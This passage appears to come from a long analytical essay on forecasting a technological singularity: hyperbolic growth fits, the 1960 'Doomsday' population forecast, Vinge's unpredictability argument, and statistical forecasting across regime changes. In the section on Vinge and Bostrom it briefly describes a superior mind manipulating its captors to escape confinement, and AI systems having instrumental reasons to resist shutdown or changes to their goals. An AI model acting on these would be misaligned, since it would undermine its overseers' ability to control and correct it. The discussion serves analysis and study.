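| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |

Smaller improvements give earlier warning. The difference between the two hypotheses grows with every improvement, so the evidence builds up roughly as the cube of the number of improvements seen. If each improvement is one eighth as large, distinguishing the hypotheses takes only about four times as many improvements, and capability has doubled about half as many times by then.

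With steps that double capability, the decision comes after nine doublings, when research is already running at more than eleven times its original rate. Even this speedup can be mistaken for steady growth, because nine random waits are very little evidence and a run of short ones can happen by chance.

A real observer would be worse off. Without knowing the initial rate, the observer would need about 1.59 times as many improvements when each is small, according to a calculation that Li and colleagues have not yet proved. For 1 percent steps, that would cut the average time left from ten months to about seven and a half. If the observer also did not know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of observations would be enough to detect every possible case, because the acceleration could be too weak to distinguish from none with that many. Testing again after each improvement,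 as a government monitor presumably would, adds chances for a false alarm that the table does not include.

Improvements are also hard to count, because an observer sees manuscripts, experiments and model releases rather than individual ideas. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by one of its models, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day after someone found a sign error. A real observer might also have useful information that the model in Li and colleagues' paper leaves out, such as direct access to the developers.

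Correctly rejecting steady growth would not establish that there is a singular date. Li and colleagues give their observer only two hypotheses, steady growth and a form of acceleration in which T* always exists. They leave out acceleration without a singular date, such as growth at speed A·log A.

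## What happened to earlier forecasts of a singular date

Forecasters have fitted hyperbolas to growing quantities for more than a century, and some of the singular dates they predicted have already come. In the best-documented case, *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

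### The population forecast of 1960

Many populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, and a logistic curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that humans might be different because they communicate. Members of a species that can form coalitions stop competing with one another and play a single game against nature, in which every extra member may help. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

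dN/dt = a0 · N^(1+1/k).

This is the growth equation with ε = 1/k. They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, discarding any that seemed to be copied from another source. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (T* − t)^0.99, with T* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years.

The estimates typically deviated from this curve by about 7 percent. The fitted ε is 1.01, so each doubling takes about half of the time left.

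The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, but an uncertainty of five and a half years either way makes the day meaningless. The date, 13 November 2026, is a Friday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the choice of day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

The paper's more serious claim is that, with the same equation and the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It puts its own error at about ten years. The errors shrink as the date gets closer, but as a share of the time remaining they fall only from about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth to about a seventh for Napoleon and the paper itself.

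Von Foerster and colleagues also extended the curve backwards, an exercise they presented as fun, and found that it reaches a single human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They wrote that technology would keep feeding everyone and that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. According to Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026), von Foerster acknowledged to *Time* soon afterwards that people would not literally fill the universe, and used the result to illustrate uncontrolled growth.

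### When the population left the curve

The formula gives 6.9 billion people at the start of 2000, when the United Nations (UN) estimate is a little over 6 billion. It gives 27 billion at the start of 2020, when the UN estimate is a little under 8 billion. For the middle of 2023 it gives 54 billion, compared with the World Bank figure of 8.062 billion that Yakovenko uses. For the middle of 2026 it gives about 480 billion. *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*, an article on the entertainment site TVOvermind, puts the present population at around 8.3 billion. It cites no source for the number, but UN projections are similar.

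Accounts of the forecast disagree about when it failed. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, puts the failure in the early 1970s. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts it around 1993 and reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections.

Both dates make sense, because growth slowed long before the population fell below the curve. In the 1960s the population was growing by about 2 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 to 1.7 percent required by the formula, so it moved ahead of the curve. Growth then slowed, while the required rate rose to 2.7 percent in 1990 and 3.7 percent in 2000. The curve caught up with the actual population in about 1993, when both were near 5.6 billion. Anyone who compared only population totals with the forecast would have noticed nothing wrong for some twenty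 years after growth began to slow.

Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population had grown mainly because more children survived, rather than because parents had more of them. Once mortality had fallen, families chose to have fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities strengthened the trend. Demographers call this process the demographic transition. Origo cites the UN's latest projection, in which the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084.

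"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" identified the change that would stop the growth it forecast, which was a cut in the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. It discussed making this cut through a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population constant. The paper described such a mechanism as extraordinarily difficult to establish, and listed proposals such as legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, largely without any such mechanism. The paper's equation could not have predicted this fall, because it contains one growth rate that can only rise with the population, N.

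Alexander (2019), in *1960*, interprets the break as cancelling a singularity in technology as well as in population. In his account, more people had meant more inventors, whose inventions allowed the world to support more people. When population growth slowed, technological progress no longer led to more researchers, and the machinery of the Industrial Revolution made up for only part of the loss. Alexander suggests that AI could restore this feedback by turning money into researchers, which would revive hyperbolic growth.

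The same substitution produces a singular date in models of automated AI research, in which research labour grows with the technology instead of with the population. If Alexander is right, the failure of the 1960 forecast is weak evidence against those models, because the link that failed was human fertility. But it does show that a feedback loop can run for centuries and then fail, and that nobody could have told from the fit to the data which link would fail or when.

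### A peak in place of the infinity

Yakovenko refitted the hyperbola with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that it holds only from about 1700 to 2000, with a singular date of 2030. Before 1700, a slower curve fits, with a singular date of 3130. The speed of growth quadrupled around 1693, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels.

These results cast doubt on the story about Charlemagne and Elizabeth. A forecaster in 1690 with Yakovenko's data would have been wrong by about 1,100 years, because a change of regime soon moved the singular date earlier. Another change in the twentieth century removed the date.

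Since 2000 the population has fallen away from his hyperbola. To describe this, Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak:

N = C / √((T* − t)² + τ²), with T* = 2030 and τ = 32 years.

This is the peaked curve used earlier as one possible continuation. With a small correction for its early part, the curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. He argues that a hyperbola must break down when its growth time, the reciprocal of the growth rate, approaches the length of a human life. On his curve, the growth time never drops below 64 years.

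The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier regularised the same hyperbola so that the population grows fastest at T* and then levels off at twice the size it has on that date. His continuation and Yakovenko's start from nearly the same past but have opposite long-run results. In 1996 Kapitza expected growth to be fastest in about 2007, and he later moved this to 2000. Yakovenko rejects the plateau because neither date is compatible with the 2030 that he gets from the data before 2000.

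The data since 2023 do not support the peak very well. Yakovenko's curve gives a population of 8.18 billion for mid-2026 and never exceeds 8.23 billion, but the population is already about 8.3 billion. The comparison is slightly unfair because he fitted World Bank figures, which run a little below the UN's, and he warns that the fit may not apply to UN data. Even so, growth would have to stop almost immediately for his maximum to hold, and the UN expects it to continue for nearly sixty years.

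He notes that a peak in 2030 is roughly compatible with the UN's 2022 low scenario, and that the UN has been moving its expected peak closer to the present. He also writes that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings. That may be fair for the general claim that a peak is coming, but allowing such a delay gives up most of what the formula added to that claim, which was the date and height of the peak.

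### Other dates

The table lists singular dates that authors have calculated for the growth of population, output or complexity. Roodman's median of 2047 for world output, discussed in the previous section, is a date of the same kind.

| Author and year | Growing quantity | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Phases of human history | 1921 or 2025 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population | 2026 |
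| Rein Taagepera, 1976 | World output | 2005 |
| Sergey Grinchenko, 2001 | Milestones of evolution | 1981 |
| Alexander Panov, 2003 | Milestones of evolution | 2004 |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Milestones of evolution, two lists | 2027 and 2029 |
| Yakovenko, 2025 | World population since 1700 | 2030 |

The table omits *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) because its population fits do not identify a single date. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette tried singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000, and obtained exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for the power of (T* − t). He regards all three as consistent with a simple hyperbola, given the scatter in the data. A later date with a slightly larger exponent therefore fits the data almost as well.

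Korotayev's dates come from lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation. One list, compiled by Theodore Modis and used by Kurzweil, has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The other, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, starts with the origin of life. Korotayev took the reciprocal of the gap between successive events as the rate of development and fitted it with a hyperbola. For Panov's list the result is

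events per year = 1.886 / (2027 − t).

The Modis list gives nearly the same curve, with a singular date of 2029. Both fits explain about 99.9 percent of the variation. Korotayev is impressed that two people independently produced lists with such similar curves from entirely different sources, and that von Foerster's date is nearly the same. But he adds that the close agreement of the dates owes much to coincidence.

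The quality of the fit is weak evidence for the date. Moving T* by 25 years changes the time between an event and T* by less than 1 percent if the event happened more than 2,500 years ago. The estimate of T* therefore depends mostly on the four more recent events in Panov's list: the start of the Middle Ages, the start of the modern period, the second industrial revolution and the information revolution. Panov calculated a date of 2004 from the same list, using a different method.

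The hyperbola could also arise because people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past. If someone picks events spaced evenly by orders of magnitude, say 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps shrink in proportion to the time before the present. The resulting curve is a hyperbola whose singular date is the day the list was made. Panov presented his calculation in November 2003, a few months before the singular date it gave.

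Taken literally, the formula for Panov's list also gives a testable prediction of six more turning points between 2003 and 2026. That is as many as in roughly the previous 5,000 years, and each would be comparable to the rise of cities or the industrial revolution. Korotayev never expected this; he interprets T* as a sign that acceleration is giving way to a slowdown, and thinks the slowdown began several decades before T*, as it did with population growth.

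Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, doubt that T* is even a sign of a slowdown. Their models explain hyperbolic growth by the recombination of existing elements, such as ideas or technologies. Because the models leave out the limiting factors that would cause a slowdown, Bellina and colleagues see practically no connection between the value of T* and the time when growth slows. The version of their model that advances in discrete steps has no singular date, as in Ord's example of yearly rounds.

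The singular date of 2005 has passed, so it can be checked against what happened. Korotayev reports that he and his colleagues found this date in a series for total world output, and that Taagepera had found the same date in 1976 with the figures then available. Bellina and colleagues describe the quantity as output per head. Both total output and output per head were finite in 2005 and have remained so. Bellina and colleagues mention that the date closely matches the financial crisis of 2008, but call this essentially a coincidence. That seems right, since major disruptions are common enough that one will usually fall within three years of any given date.

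### Financial bubbles

Didier Sornette, Johansen's co-author, has applied similar mathematics to financial bubbles, and *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* discusses finance, population and the breaking of materials together. In a bubble, a rising price attracts money, which pushes the price up further. Yakovenko notes that Fulvio Corsi and Sornette described an asset's price and the money invested in it with the same pair of equations he uses for human achievements and population.

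In Sornette's best-known model of bubbles, however, the price does not become infinite. Leaving out some oscillations that speed up as T* approaches, it follows

log(price) = A − B·(T* − t)^m, with m between 0 and 1.

At T* the price is finite, at e^A, but its growth rate is infinite. In the model, investors will hold an asset that might crash at any moment only if its price rises fast enough to compensate them for the risk. A faster rise therefore implies a higher risk of a crash, and the risk is greatest at T*. This makes the singular date the most likely time for the bubble to end, and the model gives no price after it.

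For example, suppose a crash would wipe out 30 percent of the price, and that without a crash the price would rise by a further 35 percent before T*. That rise adds 0.3 to the logarithm of the price. Dividing this by the loss of 0.3 gives a total risk of 1, so the probability that the bubble reaches T* and ends without a crash is e^(−1), or 37 percent.

This is a probability distribution for the time of a change of regime, which none of the population models provide. Because the forecast is probabilistic, a single one can't test the model. If no crash comes, the forecaster can point to the 37 percent chance that none would. Suppose a sceptic thinks that 30 percent of such price rises end in a crash anyway, rather than 63 percent. Telling the two views apart, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way, takes more than twenty independent forecasts. The forecaster would have to publish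 all of them in advance and count the price rises that end without a crash as well as those that end with one.

### Why these cases give no success rate

Stock markets produce enough bubbles for a test of this kind, but there is only one world population. Its failure to become infinite is not evidence either way, because everyone already knew it would stay finite. How long the forecast held after publication is more informative. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960 and 4 billion when growth began to slow in the early 1970s. The hyperbola had described about two thousand years of history, but the acceleration it predicted continued for less than half of one further doubling.

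By comparison, the calculation by Chan and colleagues runs through nine doublings of software quality. But the population case does not establish a general rule about how far a hyperbola can be trusted. Four forecasts in the table set dates in advance that have passed or are about to. Adams gave 1921 and 2025, Panov 2004, Taagepera 2005 and von Foerster November 2026. Even if we count all four forecasts as failures and treat them as independent, a true success rate as high as 53 percent would be compatible with the record at the usual 95 percent level.

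The four failures are not independent, because population, output and the milestones of civilisation are different measures of one history, and the same slowdown in population growth affects several of them. If the four count as one failure, the upper limit on the success rate rises to 95 percent. The cases are also not a random sample, since a hyperbola with a striking date is more likely to be published and remembered than one that fitted badly.

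It is also unclear what should count as a success. Population growth did change between 1960 and 2026, so someone who thinks T* marks a change of regime could count the population forecast as a success. But the change began more than fifty years before the forecast date, and people who accepted that the hyperbola must end have disagreed about what replaces it. Kapitza expected a plateau, Yakovenko expects a decline from 2030, and the UN expects growth until the 2080s.

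## Whether systems more intelligent than humans can be predicted at all

Predicting what happens after very capable AI arrives is harder than ordinary forecasting because the minds that shape events may by then be more intelligent than the forecaster. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, based his case for a singularity on this difficulty. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

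### Vinge's argument

Vinge first ran into the problem while writing fiction. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

As premises and a conclusion, the argument of the 1993 essay runs roughly as follows:

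1. Technology will create minds more intelligent than humans.
2. These minds will then drive events.
3. Our models of events describe a world driven by human minds.
4. Humans cannot predict what a more intelligent mind will do, so they cannot replace the old models with better ones.
5. Therefore, humans cannot predict events after that point.

The argument requires neither an infinite quantity nor a growth equation. Premise 4 does not depend on how fast AI improves, so the argument would apply equally if AI rose slowly to somewhat above the human level and then stopped at a ceiling. Vinge did expect a runaway in which minds create still more intelligent minds on ever shorter time scales, and Aghion and colleagues read him as predicting infinite output at a finite date. But he estimated his date by extrapolating the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it is not a T*. He wrote that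 he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge accepted that the first premise might be false. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the time could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power, and progress might level off before any machine "woke up".

Vinge defended the second premise by arguing that competition would defeat any ban and that confinement would fail. His example was a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Vinge was predicting what a superior mind would achieve without knowing what advice it would give, and premise 4 seems to rule out such predictions.

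Vinge could reply that the captive is only a human mind running fast, which he called weak superhumanity. He thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different, just as a thousand years of thinking would not give a dog's mind human insights. But we would also be making a prediction about strong superhumanity if we said that it could presumably escape because a weakly superhuman mind could.

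Vinge later defended a weaker conclusion. In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the essay in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his reply, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In *Singularity* (1998), a post in the discussion that followed, Hanson found this hard to object to and accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Nine days later, Hanson complained that the concept now seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

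The weaker claim doesn't support the original conclusion, since people can predict some things about what they don't understand. Finney (1998), another participant, suggested that we might be like ants to such minds and still predict some of their behaviour, as ants predict some of ours.

### Three schools of thought

People often confuse Vinge's argument with claims about growth. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), which gives each school a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

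| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | The future after their creation is absolutely unpredictable |
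| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that can improve intelligence create a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, and the loop produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, past the creation of superhuman AI to make predictions about 2099. The Event Horizon school would reject any such prediction, and the Intelligence Explosion school would expect progress to be much faster than the extrapolation implies.

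Models with a singular date combine the feedback loop of the Intelligence Explosion with the smooth curve of Accelerating Change. Even the strong claim about the loop involves no infinity, because intelligence stops rising at physical limits. A singular date also does not require superhuman minds, since METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model only matched people at every task length. A growth equation could therefore break down at T* without human foresight failing, or the reverse.

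### Predicting the result without the moves

The strong form of premise 4 comes from an argument about chess. If you knew where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move in every position, you could play as well as it did by copying its moves. Someone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore can't know all its moves in advance, but may still be able to predict the result of a game.

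Suppose one player's rating is D points higher than the other's. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation, gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. If a spectator can guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, and the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is about one in a trillion. Yet the spectator can calculate the expected score before the game from the two ratings alone. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99, so a larger gap in skill makes the result more predictable, although the moves may be even harder to guess.

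The figure of 0.91 is a determinate prediction, since everyone who applies the formula to the same ratings gets it, but it does not specify the mix of wins, draws and losses. The stronger player might win 91 percent of the games and lose the rest, or win 82 percent and draw the rest. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* points out that even a lead of 500 or 600 points does not guarantee a win every time. The formula also has to be checked against real games. FIDE found that results did not match its published table and adjusted the rating system in March 2024 to make them match again.

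Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim that we can't predict a smarter agent's exact moves to domains too complicated for perfect play. At noughts and crosses, a careful person can always force a draw, however intelligent the opponent. A reader's comment on the entry objects that a person could also predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but a person checking one position a minute would need about 190 years to match one second of work by a machine that checks 100 million positions a second. If we can inspect a program, the barrier to predicting its moves may therefore be lack of time more than lack of understanding.

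Yudkowsky calls the resulting state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty. As we become more confident that a system is intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about what they will achieve. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue. In each position, you write down a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You then have the same expectations for either player's next move, but very different expectations for the game. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, and your chances of winning have fallen.

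A forecaster's beliefs about the result of a chess game with Deep Blue contain information that is missing from the forecaster's probabilities for the individual moves, namely that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win. Arbital explains that this is possible only because nobody can work out all the consequences of each move.

In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You cannot predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, and you would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of the city. A growth equation instead calculates each state from the one before, so it gives no prediction once the sequence ends at T*. A prediction based on a goal does not require calculating the intermediate steps, so it could in principle apply after T* without a continuation.

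One commenter on the essay argued that this is unremarkable, since someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. That seems right, but the forecaster has to know what the system is aiming for and that it has the means to get there. A thermostat connected to a weak heater will miss its target on a cold enough night, and a chess master who is letting a child win will score below the predicted 0.91.

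### Three sources of knowledge about goals

The rules of chess define winning, but a growth model contains no such information about what an AI system is trying to do, because its A measures only how capable the system is. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a particular island. We could therefore know A exactly at every date and still not know the system's goal.

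Bostrom nevertheless thinks the behaviour of a superintelligent system need not be impossible to predict, and he describes three ways of going about it.

If designers can specify a system's goal correctly, and that goal stays fixed as the system improves, we can predict that the system will pursue it, and more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. We could then make some predictions before the system exists if we know who will build it and what they want.

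A digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, and perhaps keep them even after someone enhances it. This assumes the copy is faithful, and Bostrom warns that the copying, or later changes to the mind, could easily corrupt its goals.

Forecasters can predict some behaviour from convergent instrumental reasons, which are reasons to pursue intermediate aims that are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a system with a goal to achieve in the future usually has a reason to stay in existence until then and to prevent changes to its final goals. The forecaster needs to know almost nothing about the final goal, but must assume that the system has one, that the goal extends into the future, and that the system recognises what would serve it. Bostrom expects this method to work better for more intelligent systems, because they are more likely to recognise such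 reasons.

The third method needs the least information but also predicts the least. Bostrom lists exceptions to the claim about final goals. For example, a system might change its own goals to make its promises credible to others, or because a complicated goal takes up too much storage. Survival is also loosely defined for software, which can copy itself exactly, so the method doesn't tell us whether any particular copy will survive. And although many possible goals favour survival, the goals of real systems may not be among them. In a 2014 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher concluded that convergence makes superintelligent systems "slightly more predictable".

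Predicting a system's first steps is also not enough to predict the outcome. A system that counts sand and a system that calculates digits of pi may both start by protecting themselves and gathering resources. An observer who correctly predicted those steps would still not know what the system would use the resources for.

### Whether social science would still apply

The third premise is that our models describe a world driven by human minds. Hanson disputes this in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy run by "ems". According to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, these are whole-brain emulations, software copies of human brains, which Hanson expects sometime in the next century. He uses standard results from economics and other social sciences to work out how ems would live, work and govern themselves.

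Hanson's main argument in *Social Science Critics* is that economic theory was never closely tied to real human minds. He points out that formal models usually contain "quite alien creatures", agents who are perfectly rational and never forget anything or make mistakes. If a theory built on such agents fits people today, he reasons, it can plausibly fit ems (brain emulations). He adds that economic theories work reasonably well for very different countries and for societies thousands of years ago.

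Hanson's post quotes several critics. The political scientist Henry Farrell doubts that social science is much use for prediction. Jonathan Cowie, who comes from the biological sciences, thinks that results about biological creatures will not apply to what is in effect machine code. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thinks the ems are too rational, because copies of humans might not want the short lives and long retirements that Hanson describes.

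Rafal Smigrodzki raises the more damaging objection that ems could study their own minds and test changes on millions of copies, so they might not stay human for long. Much of the research on humans would then no longer apply to them. J. Storrs Hall similarly observes that all the existing social science can be assumed to hold only in Hanson's version of emulation, where people can copy brains but don't understand them well enough to change them freely.

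Hanson replies that useful redesigns of the brain would come slowly because it is a large, complex system that nobody designed to be easy to modify. He adds that most theories are not very sensitive to such details. His first point concerns how long ems would stay like us, and does not cover AI systems that were never modeled on a human brain. A reader's comment on the post suggests a sensible distinction between economics, which might describe even extraterrestrials, and habits such as forming couples or taking holidays, which there is no reason to expect them to share.

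Even the economic predictions hold only under certain conditions. The economist Bryan Caplan writes on Econlib that Hanson's book relies above all on the Malthusian model, in which population grows until wages fall to subsistence, and that this model has failed for biological humans for centuries. It could still hold for ems, because copying a worker would be much quicker than raising one. But the model's record among humans doesn't settle whether its conditions would hold in a world of ems, so someone has to judge that.

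In *Finale*, the closing chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues against premise 4. If nobody could foresee the behaviour of smarter creatures, he says, social scientists should be worse at predicting people smarter than themselves, which seems incorrect to him. This comparison is fair for minds not much more intelligent than ours, but it is weaker evidence about very different minds because, as Bostrom puts it, all human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster among possible minds. Ems are close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, and a 2016 review calls the book too conservative to address later eras, when more unusual minds may dominate.

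Hanson accepts a limit on foresight but ties it to the pace of change. He told Fox Business in *Why Our Crystal Balls Are Shrinking* (2016) that people can see ahead through "a certain number of doublings" of the economy, however many years those take. Such a limit would be severe on a hyperbola, because no finite number of doublings reaches the singular date. If it also applied to software quality in the example from Chan and colleagues, where the singular date comes at 19.0 months, a forecaster who could see through four doublings would see 12.5 months ahead, and one who could see through eight would see 16.8 months ahead.

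### Limits that hold for any mind

Some predictions from physics do not depend on goals or human nature. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away. If nothing travels faster than light, nothing an AI system does on Earth at T* can affect that star for about 4.2 years. This holds in every continuation consistent with known physics, so it is a determinate prediction about the period after T*.

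The prediction is also compatible with almost any outcome. It would hold whether AI stalled at T* or launched probes at nearly the speed of light the same day. The limit on energy use is similarly loose. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. A civilisation confined to the solar system for its first few years could hardly use more than the Sun's output, but that leaves a range of 13 orders of magnitude above present use. The kinds of ceiling discussed earlier would narrow the range only if we knew which of them applied.

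Some physical limits on prediction apply to any mind. AI Impacts, a research group, describes one in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a bumper after 12 bounces. No mind can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, so none can predict its path beyond that point. A measurement a thousand times finer, if it were possible, would add only about four bounces.

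We can therefore predict that a superintelligent system will also be unable to foresee the path of a freely bouncing ball for long. But it may still be able to control where the ball goes. A good pinball player can't predict the next 12 bounces either, but keeps the ball in play by reacting to each one with the flippers.

Our physics could be wrong, and a superior mind might find a way around the limits we believe in, as a defender of Vinge might object. But this is a doubt about particular physical theories, whose evidence does not come from observing how human minds behave. Premise 3 therefore gives no reason to discard those theories along with our models of markets or governments.

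### Which predictions survive

Vinge's argument affects different kinds of prediction very differently. The table shows how it applies to predictions about the world ten years after superhuman AI begins to drive events.

| Statement | What it depends on | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing AI has done in those ten years has affected a star 20 light years away | The speed of light | Yes, whatever the systems want |
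| A careful person can still draw every game of noughts and crosses | A known perfect strategy | Yes |
| An AI system that is trying to win at chess beats every human | A known goal, fixed rules and greater skill | Yes, while those conditions hold |
| Work that copies can do pays little more than the cost of running a copy | Cheap copying and competitive markets | Only if both exist |
| AI systems have tried to avoid being switched off | Lasting goals that a shutdown would frustrate | As a probability that nobody knows how to calculate |
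| AI systems have used most of their resources for a particular purpose | Their final goals | Only if we know those goals |
| A particular new technology exists and works in a particular way | The detailed content of future discoveries | No |

The last row would fail even without superhuman minds. Anyone who could describe a future invention in full detail would already have invented it, whether it was the steam engine or something an AI system will design. Forecasters have usually worked around this by predicting what inventions would do, such as make travel faster, and by assuming that people would keep wanting roughly the same things. With superhuman AI, much more of the world could depend on discoveries that nobody can describe in advance, and forecasters would need separate support for their assumptions about what the AI inventors want.

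## Statistical forecasting across a change of regime

A statistical forecast relies on a relation estimated from past data, so it can fail when that relation changes. Oil shocks, wars and new monetary policies have often ruined economic forecasts from models that fitted the past well. *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (Clements and Hendry, 1999) attributes the worst failures mainly to shifts in the mean to which a process keeps returning.

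### When the mean shifts

Suppose AI capability grows by 10 percent in an average month and that, whenever growth is above or below this mean, half of the gap closes by the next month. Leaving out random shocks, the forecast is

next month's growth = 10 + 0.5·(this month's growth − 10).

Now suppose the true mean falls to 4 percent and the forecaster doesn't notice. The table compares the original model with two alternatives. One is an intercept correction, which adjusts each forecast by the model's error from the month before. The other uses the previous month's growth as the forecast.

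| Months after the shift | Actual growth | Original model | With intercept correction | Same as last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 8.5% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 7.4% | 4.4% | 4.8% |

Once growth has settled at 4 percent, the original model still forecasts 7 percent every month, because it treats 4 percent as a temporary dip below 10. Its good fit to the earlier data doesn't prevent this permanent 3-point error, since the model was exactly right until the mean changed.

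Both alternatives soon remove most of the error, but neither helps in the first month, because no error has been observed yet. The intercept correction also carries forward last month's whole error, which includes that month's random shock as well as any shift. If no shift has happened, this doubles the variance of the forecast errors. Other changes increase forecast error much less than a shift in the mean does. If growth were close to 10 percent and a fifth of any gap closed each month instead of half, the old model's forecasts would be almost as accurate as before.

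A hyperbola leaves very little time for corrections. Suppose that T* is 19 months away, as in the example from Chan and colleagues, and that capability follows the curve with a ceiling of 1,000, one of the three curves with almost the same past. In month 18, a forecaster with monthly readings would see 18.0, about 5 percent below the hyperbola's 19.0. The next reading comes on the singular date, when the hyperbola's forecast is infinite and lowering it by 5 percent makes no difference. By month 20, capability has levelled off at 1,000, and a forecast of no change is right from then on. On the curve that peaks at 100, the same forecast made in month 20 would be about double the actual value in month 21. A forecaster can therefore use these methods to adjust to a change of regime after it happens, but not to predict beforehand what will follow it.

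### Averaging over functional forms

A forecaster who does not know which curve is right can average the predictions of several. Before looking at the data, the forecaster gives each curve a prior weight, the probability that it is the right one. The forecaster then multiplies each weight by the curve's likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that curve were right, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

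Take the three curves from the earlier comparison, with weights of 0.5 for the ceiling of 1,000, 0.3 for the ceiling of a million and 0.2 for the peak of 100. At t = 0.9 the forecaster measures capability, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 1.0, or 10 percent. Suppose the reading is 10.0, exactly what the higher ceiling implies. The lower ceiling implies 9.78, which is only 0.22 standard deviations away, so its likelihood relative to the higher ceiling is

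exp(−0.22²/2) ≈ 0.975.

The weights hardly move. The table also shows what happens if measurement error produces a reading of 9 or 11.

| Curve | Prior weight | After a reading of 9 | After a reading of 10 | After a reading of 11 | Level at t = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 50% | 54% | 49% | 44% | 1,000 |
| Ceiling of 1,000,000 | 30% | 27% | 30% | 34% | 1,000,000 |
| Peak of 100 | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% | 9.95 |

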